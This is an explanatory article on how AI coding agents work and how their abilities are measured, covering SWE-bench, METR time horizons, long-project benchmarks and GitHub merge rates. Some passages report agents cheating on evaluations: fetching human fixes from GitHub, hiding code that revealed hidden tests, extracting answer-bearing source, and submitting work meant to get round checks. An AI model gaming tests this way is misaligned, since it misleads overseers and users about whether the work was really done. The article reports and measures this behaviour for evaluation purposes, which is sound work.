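# What AI coding agents can and cannot do, and why the answer changes with each model

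## What is a coding agent, and what counts as finishing a task?

A coding agent is a computer program that writes and changes other programs. It combines a language model, the kind of AI system that produces text, with software that lets the model read a project's files, edit them and run commands until it submits a change. The user types a request in ordinary English, and the agent returns the changed code minutes or hours later. Two of the best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent edits and runs the code itself, whereas users of earlier chatbots had to paste the chatbot's code into the project, run it and copy any error messages back.

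Programmers now give coding agents much of their ordinary work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. About 56% of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, and the rest were for other work such as running software, planning changes and analysing data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had given it one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated those durations, and they describe the tasks people requested, which Codex may not have completed. LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) that by October, Anthropic's model Claude was writing 90%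 of its own code.

### One bug report, step by step

In an invented example, a volunteer project makes booking software for sports halls. The treasurer of one hall reports that the monthly export leaves out bookings on the last day of the month, and a developer passes the bug report to a coding agent.

The agent then works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from the bug report, standing instructions, a list of available tools and some details of the working folder. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. Here it makes a tool call to search the project for the word "export". The software runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the longer text back to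 the model.

The next tool call opens the file that builds the export. The code only includes bookings up to midnight at the start of the 31st, so it leaves out that day's bookings. The model issues an edit that moves the cut-off to the first of the next month, then a command to run the project's tests. One test fails because, for December, the new code tries to use a thirteenth month. That error message goes into the prompt too, the model corrects the edit, and the tests pass. Then the model writes a message ("I fixed the month-end export") instead of making another tool call, and the loop ends.

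On a shared project, the agent usually submits such work as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project and decides which changes enter it, then merges or rejects the pull request.

Fixing a small bug might take a dozen passes through the loop. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each one lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, so when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

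### The model and the harness

Developers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the instructions and tools, and controls which parts of the history the model sees and when the work stops. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the software to a body. Lynch uses "agent" for the software alone, though researchers more often mean the model and software together. A clumsy harness can hold back a good model. Lynch left an agent on a long job overnight and found in the morning that it had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch, a working copy of the code.

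The harness matters more when the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave one small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same 169 bug-fixing tasks under two configurations of one harness. The plain configuration kept the whole history in the window and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated a failing command. With a window of only 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the plain configuration solved 43 tasks and the other solved 72. With a window about thirteen times as large, the two solved similar numbers of tasks.

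Under ordinary conditions, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on 45 hard tasks. Switching harnesses changed whether a model passed or failed on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning it in the same harness. Switching models changed the result on 26%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in each harness. But on a larger and easier set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode does not let the model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. A score therefore measures a model and harness together.

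### Tests, reviewers and users

Did the agent fix the booking export? There are at least three ways to decide, and they can disagree.

The simplest way to check whether an agent has finished a task is to run tests, which are small programs that exercise part of the project and check the result. Researchers judge the agent's submission by running hidden tests, which the agent does not see. The usual format comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then checked that the tests ran, which left 2,294 tasks. For each task, the agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. The codebases average about 3,000 files, but the human fix typically changed about 33 lines in one or two files.

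Two kinds of test then decide the result. At least one must fail on the old code and pass on the new, which shows that the bug is gone. The others, a median of 51 per task, passed before the change and must still pass. They are meant to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. In the booking example, a new test would check that the March export includes a booking on 31 March. A careless fix could pass that test but put a booking at midnight on 1 April into both months, which an older test might catch.

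The verdict is all or nothing. In Lewis's example, a patch that repairs seven of ten target tests makes real progress, but the task still counts as failed. The verdict is also reliable only if the agent has no access to the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original human fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

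In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Researchers later selected 500 of the more dependable tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which leading models have now largely solved. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, passed 422 of 447 tasks. It also passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, which Liu and Han had set apart. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other descendants that extend the format to other programming languages, issues that include images, new features and longer jobs.

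The second judge is the maintainer, who reads the change as well as running it, and who often would not merge code that passes its tests. Suppose the booking software already has a function that works out where a month ends, which the invoice page uses, but the agent doesn't find it and writes another. Every test passes, but the project now has two versions of the same rule to keep consistent, and a careful maintainer would send the pull request back. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026) describes a similar problem from daily practice. Russo leads an engineering team and no longer writes code by hand, but finds agents bad at noticing when existing code needs reorganising before anyone adds to it.

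The last person to consider is the treasurer, who wanted the work done and needs the export to match the invoices. The invoices use local time and the export uses Greenwich time, so the two still differ on late-evening bookings in summer. This isn't in the bug report, the tests don't cover it, and the maintainer may never notice.

This gap appears in real work too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. On flights from 2007, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain. Although the hidden check was sound, it overstated the improvement an airline would get by using the program the following year.

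User satisfaction is hard to measure at scale, and the figure depends heavily on how strict the measure is. Anthropic had a model read each Claude Code session and judge whether the user got what they wanted. Among sessions where the user showed at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91 to 92% reached at least partial success. Only 28 to 33% reached "verified" success, which required both a model judgement of full success and hard evidence such as passing tests or saved work. Some of that difference reflects missing evidence rather than failure, since many satisfied users leave without confirming that the work succeeded. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

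### Why one attempt is not enough to know

The same agent can fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next, even if nothing has changed. A language model produces its output one token at a time, choosing each token partly at random. One run might open the export file first and another the calendar file. The agent adds what it reads to its prompt, which affects its next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Runs still diverged with the randomness set to zero, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch their work introduce small differences.

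The most common measure of success is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and an agent's pass@1 on a benchmark is the average over those tasks. Most published figures are rough estimates because they come from running each task once. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A two-point lead between agents that were each run once is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

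An average also doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. A pass@1 of 50% could mean that the agent always solves half the tasks and never the rest, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. Two other measures help distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of success on a single attempt, pass@k as a measure of success with retries, and pass^k as a measure of consistency.

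Bjarnason and colleagues give all three figures for DeepSWE-preview, an older and fairly weak model. It had a pass@1 of 34.4%, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and solved 15.5% all five times. If every attempt at every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 88% and under 1%. If the model had always solved some tasks and never the others, both would have been 34.4%. The actual figures fall between these extremes because the model solved some tasks reliably, could not solve others, and had mixed success on many tasks, where the result of each attempt depended on chance.

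Newer models can have steadier total scores from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code. On the web-application tasks of *EvoWeb* (2026), the grade of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent with a steady total may still solve different tasks each time, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others.

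### The task boundary

All this makes "can the agent do it?" an incomplete question. The line between the tasks an agent finishes and the tasks it fails, its task boundary, depends on the standard of success (*S*), the reliability demanded (*r*), the context supplied (*C*) and the help allowed (*H*). A task lies inside the boundary when

$$P(\text{success by standard } S \mid C, H) \ge r.$$

Suppose the developer runs the agent on the booking bug ten times, each time from the same bug report and with no further help. The numbers are invented.

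| Standard of success | Successes in ten attempts | Able, if 80% is required? | Able, if 50% is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | 9 | yes | yes |
| Maintainer would merge it | 6 | no | yes |
| Export agrees with the invoices | 2 | no | no |

For the same agent and the same bug, three answers are "yes" and three are "no". Someone who has read a benchmark score and someone who keeps the hall's accounts could disagree about this agent without either being wrong. The reliability column matters as much as the standard. An agent's time horizon, a common measure of how long a task it can finish, usually assumes a 50% success rate, which is far too low for work that nobody will check.

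The same agent can succeed more often when it has more context. If the developer attaches the treasurer's email about the invoices, which makes the time-zone problem clear, the agent might succeed eight times instead of two. Russo starts each job by giving the agent chat threads, documents and past issues before working out a plan with it.

Help also changes how many tasks an agent finishes. If the maintainer may send the pull request back once with the comment "use the function we already have", six acceptable changes might become nine. In practice, people help a lot. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to build and what would count as done, and left about 80% of the decisions about how to carry it out to Claude. The quality of that steering affected the results. Sessions whose users seemed to be novices at the task reached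 verified success 15% of the time, about half the rate of the others. On a SWE-bench task, the agent gets the issue and the code but can't ask anyone for help.

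## How long a task can agents finish?

To compare the limits of different agents, researchers most often measure tasks by how long they take a human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the agent can work alone, and the agent usually needs much less time.

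### Timing people

The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the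 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

These task lengths are rough. In a technical note that March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average. If three contractors give up and a fourth finishes in an hour, the task counts as one hour long, though it was harder than most one-hour jobs. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

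Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its researchers' own peers. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is much less vulnerable, because it stays the same if every task's time is wrong by the same factor. The bias would distort the growth rate only if it differed between short and long tasks, for example because stronger contractors took the harder ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

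### From pass rates to a horizon

The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Programs and reviewers search the runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(b\,\log_2(t/h)\right)}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-b}$, so a large *b* means success falls quickly as tasks get longer.

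The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set *p* to 0.8. The exponential must then equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is one quarter, so

$$b\,\log_2(t_{80}/h) = -\ln 4, \qquad t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4/b}.$$

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so *b* is 1.386/2.45, about 0.57. The curve then predicts 66% success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. An agent with a "two-hour horizon" therefore fails about a third of one-hour tasks, and a developer who needs it to succeed 80% of the time should give it tasks of 25 minutes or less.

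By the same arithmetic, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The fitted curve can put a model's 50% horizon below the length of tasks it solves more than half the time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had solved no tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The essay also objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 tasks.

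An agent can get a lower headline score by doing better on short tasks. In its March note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

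Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are instead about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The 80% horizon is therefore less certain than the 50% horizon, though it is more useful for deciding what to delegate.

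### The estimates so far

GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. The table gives estimates for some later models. The two for Claude Opus come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% horizon (95% interval, where given) | Source |
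|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 min | *How to game the METR plot* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | Metavert |

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates show horizons doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023, or growing roughly sevenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives the growth rate from the same update as tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months.

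The growth rate holds up under most criticism of the method. ErnestScribbler's variations on the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But equal steps on METR's chart may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

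On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve a little too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

This matters much less than the width of the intervals. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months apart. In that time, horizons doubled every two and a half months if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, or every five months if it was at the bottom of its interval. A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

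METR acknowledges that the suite is running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, it has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so METR has very little evidence about the limit of a model that can do most of the suite.

### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, the difficulty in measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding which successes to count, because METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

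METR's usual rule is to count cheating runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the informative long tasks then have no data left. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The usual rule is reasonable for measuring how often the agent does the work as asked, but it is too harsh as a measure of ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly.

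In November, METR published a new and harder set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

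### What length leaves out

Like pass@1, a 50% horizon averages over tasks that the agent always solves and tasks that it never solves. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models in their data. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed, while a curve based only on task length would predict about 60%.

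For a developer, this means that retrying helps with only some failures, and that something other than task length decides many outcomes. Two tasks can take a person equally long even if one requires a lot of typing and the other a single hard idea.

The length of task an agent can finish depends heavily on the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate at all with a model's success, and METR did not know why.

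METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Transformer calls them contrived. METR largely agrees, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of only by an automatic check.

The human times also need careful interpretation, because METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project. In the booking software from the last section, the maintainer who wrote the monthly export might fix it in ten minutes, while a contractor new to the code might need an hour. METR would record something close to an hour. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An agent's horizon would be shorter if it were measured in the maintainer's time.

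Agents may have a shorter time horizon in AI companies' own research than METR's estimates suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete on their own 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at around two or three hours. In the same month, METR's estimate was 12 hours for a model that was already nine months old. Success also varies widely by task. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

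Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, at an 80% success rate. But Naam uses horizons extrapolated from models' scores on a general index of AI benchmarks, rather than horizons METR measured, and these estimates fall in a range where METR considers its own suite unreliable. Some of the 33-fold gap may therefore come from the extrapolation, and some from the messiness of real research. The direction of the gap is plausible, since METR's own work on messier tasks points the same way.

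The usual figures may also make agents look too weak. People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 50% or 80% threshold may hold agents to a standard that human experts don't meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The idea is sound, but the result depends on how often the contractors failed, and METR recruited them mainly to measure how long successful attempts take. A contractor who gave up on a task after an afternoon might have finished it in an ordinary job.

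### Projects that take people weeks

Some agents can already finish projects far longer than any of METR's 228 tasks if the goal is specified exactly. The clearest evidence is *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

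The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by memorising the answers to the others.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 still failed the task because its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing a rare case in a minor command. All-or-nothing scoring can be harsh on a project of this size.

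The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex programs. According to launch material quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

These successes probably overstate what agents could do with an unfamiliar project of the same length. The original programs are open-source, so their code may have been in the models' training data. But Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that it probably doesn't explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had partly memorised. The human times are only estimates, and for gotree the highest is more than eight times the lowest. As a toolkit with 40 commands, gotree is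 also partly a collection of smaller jobs. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and although gotree needs a common structure, some of the estimated 2 to 17 weeks would go on pieces that hardly affect one another.

Agents did much worse on *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 projects that its contributors estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one project the agent writes a C compiler in the language Rust, and in another it builds a chat service like Slack. The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every project, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination solved more than 30%. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results predate Claude Opus 5.5.

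The time allowed explains part of the difference from MirrorCode. Agents in SWE-Marathon had between 2 and 10 hours and weren't told the limit. MirrorCode's current leaderboard allows seven days per attempt, and an agent worked on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks for 19 days. Opus 4.7's 14-hour run on gotree would have exceeded the time limit on every SWE-Marathon project. Of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues examined, 31% were timeouts.

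More time would not have helped most of the other failed runs. In 42% of the failures the agent submitted code that did not work, and in another 8% it stopped too early. Long runs also tended to repeat the same steps. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row, and among Claude Code's runs the pass rate fell from 42% to 3% as the longest streak of identical calls grew. The repetition may be more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of it, but a developer can spot it in the log without understanding the code.

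Cheating was common here as well. In 13.8% of all runs the agent tried some kind of shortcut, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to get round the checks. None of these 132 submissions passed. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and only MiniMax M2.7 never did. Desai and colleagues had used another agent to look for exploits in each project before accepting it. They treat their count as a minimum because some cheating leaves no trace.

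Both benchmarks fix the whole goal at the start, whereas in a real project new requests keep arriving. They differ in how the agent can check its work. In MirrorCode, it can run the original program whenever it is unsure of the right output. Most SWE-Marathon projects offer some visible tests, but the final checks are stricter, and some also cover speed or whether a person could comfortably use the interface. In all but two of the 526 failures, a language model that read the logs found signs of inadequate checking. Because nearly every failure showed these signs, they can't explain why one run failed and another passed. Better testing would not have fixed the code by itself, but it might have shown the agent that it wasn't finished.

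## Which kinds of change do open-source projects accept from agents?

GitHub records every public pull request and whether the project merged it, so it shows what happens to agents' work on real projects rather than on benchmark tasks that researchers chose. Projects merge agents' documentation changes most often and their performance improvements least often. But a merge rate is a weak measure of ability, because it also depends on which tasks people delegate, which projects they work on and whether anyone else reviews the result.

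Most of the evidence comes from the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: Codex, Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Copilot and Devin submit work from their own accounts. The other three use the account of the developer who launched them, so researchers have to identify their pull requests by traces such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude. If a developer removes those traces, the pull request is missing from the data.

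Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects, each with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, so they predate GPT-5, which has a two-hour time horizon.

### Documentation near the top, performance at the bottom

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests from the subset. All were in projects with permissive licences, had been merged or closed, and had drawn a comment or review from someone other than their creator. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) use the whole subset and count pull requests that were still open as not merged. The table gives the share merged in each case. Entries marked "about" are averages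 of Rahman and colleagues' rates for each agent, weighted by the agent's number of pull requests.

| Kind of change | Closed, with an outside comment or review | Whole subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chores, such as updating version numbers | 84.0% | about 69% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 84% |
| Automated checks | 75.0% | 79% |
| Build scripts | 72.5% | 74% |
| Reorganising code | 71.2% | about 70% |
| New features | 66.1% | about 71% |
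| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 64% |
| Tests | 61.5% | about 79% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 55% |

In both columns, documentation pull requests have a high merge rate and performance pull requests a low one, but the order of the categories in between changes. The rate for chores is 15 points lower in the second column than in the first, and the rate for tests is 17 points higher, probably because Codex wrote 86% of the test pull requests. Codex has the highest merge rate in the whole subset, but Pinna and colleagues' filter kept only 9% of its pull requests, against 44% of Copilot's. The performance figure is less certain than the others because only 340 pull requests in the whole subset were for performance. Merging one also does not show that it made the program faster.

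Finer categories show a similar pattern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected 220,612 pull requests from 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025 and sorted the 9,428 written by agents into 24 topics. Projects usually merged more than 80% of changes to dependencies, licences, image files and automated workflows. They merged a smaller share of changes to code that calls a language model, to model evaluation and to JSON templates, which define the structure of data that other parts of a program rely on. The researchers suggest that the first group is easier because it hardly touches the rest of the program.

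Projects also reject some pull requests written by people, so these rates need a human comparison. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code from February to April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Both sets were submitted to the same 157 projects, which merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. No further commits were needed for 54.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the merged human ones.

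Using the same developers and projects removes two large sources of bias, but the agent and the humans still did different work. About 19% of the agent's merged pull requests involved tests, compared with 5% of the humans', and 40% had more than one purpose, compared with 12%. The gap also dates from when Claude Code's main model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour.

### Which agent do projects accept most often?

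The answer depends on which pull requests the researchers count. In the next table, the first two columns come from Ehsani et al. and Pinna et al., and the last two from the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh et al. studied.

| Agent | Whole subset | Closed, with an outside comment or review | Python projects | Python projects, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
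| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

Codex leads Copilot by 40 points in the first column and by 10 in the second, although both columns cover the same months of the same dataset. Much of Codex's lead comes from pull requests on which nobody but their creator commented.

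The mix of tasks can also distort a comparison. Suppose agent A is better than agent B at both documentation and features, but A's users mostly ask it for features. If projects accept features less often than documentation, A could have a lower overall acceptance rate than B.

| | Documentation merged | Features merged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 54 of 90 (60%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
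| Agent B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |

A is 10 points better at each kind of work and 14 points worse overall. An overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by how often the agent gets that task:

$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 63\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 77\%.$$

If both agents did equal amounts of each kind of work, A would score 75% and B 65%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

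The mix of tasks differs between agents. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, and bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's. But the mix of tasks does not explain why Codex has a higher acceptance rate than Copilot. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, Codex's rate is higher for all ten kinds of task, and Copilot's overall rate would still be about 43% if it had the same mix of tasks as Codex.

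The mix of projects matters more. Some projects merge nearly everything and others merge little, so an agent does well if its users mostly work on the first kind. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model that gives each project its own baseline merge rate. The adjustment put Claude Code ahead of Codex, which had led by 14 points in the raw data. Codex's raw lead is therefore weak evidence that it was the better agent. The new gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18), so it does not show that Claude Code was better either.

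Projects differ more in how they treat agents' work than in how they treat people's. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found that, across 280 projects, the variance between projects in how readily they rejected pull requests was 2.4 times as large for agents as for humans. Written policies on AI contributions were too rare to test whether they explain the difference. A project's past behaviour is a better guide to what it will accept. For performance fixes, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) estimates that each additional ten percentage points in a project's earlier merge rate for agents raises the odds of acceptance by 30%.

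A reversal also appears in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which studied 71,677 pull requests by six agents up to October 2025. Pull requests with a line crediting a co-author merged 55.6% of the time, and those without one 77.5%. Without Codex, however, those with the line merged 24 points more often than the others. Codex wrote half of all the pull requests, almost never added the line, and had 83% of its pull requests merged, so the overall gap is not good evidence that projects distrust work openly credited to a co-author.

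### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and read the 562 still online. Of these, 228 closed without a meaningful response from a person. Another 142 duplicated other work, 99 failed the project's builds or tests, and 24 added something the maintainers did not want. The researchers recorded incorrect or incomplete code as the main reason in only 34, although code that nobody reviewed may have been wrong too.

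Duplicate pull requests often reflect how people use agents more than the quality of the code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79% of the pull requests in the same subset were open at the same time as another agent pull request. If a developer has an agent attempt a bug fix three times and merges the best attempt, the other two count as rejections in the agent's record.

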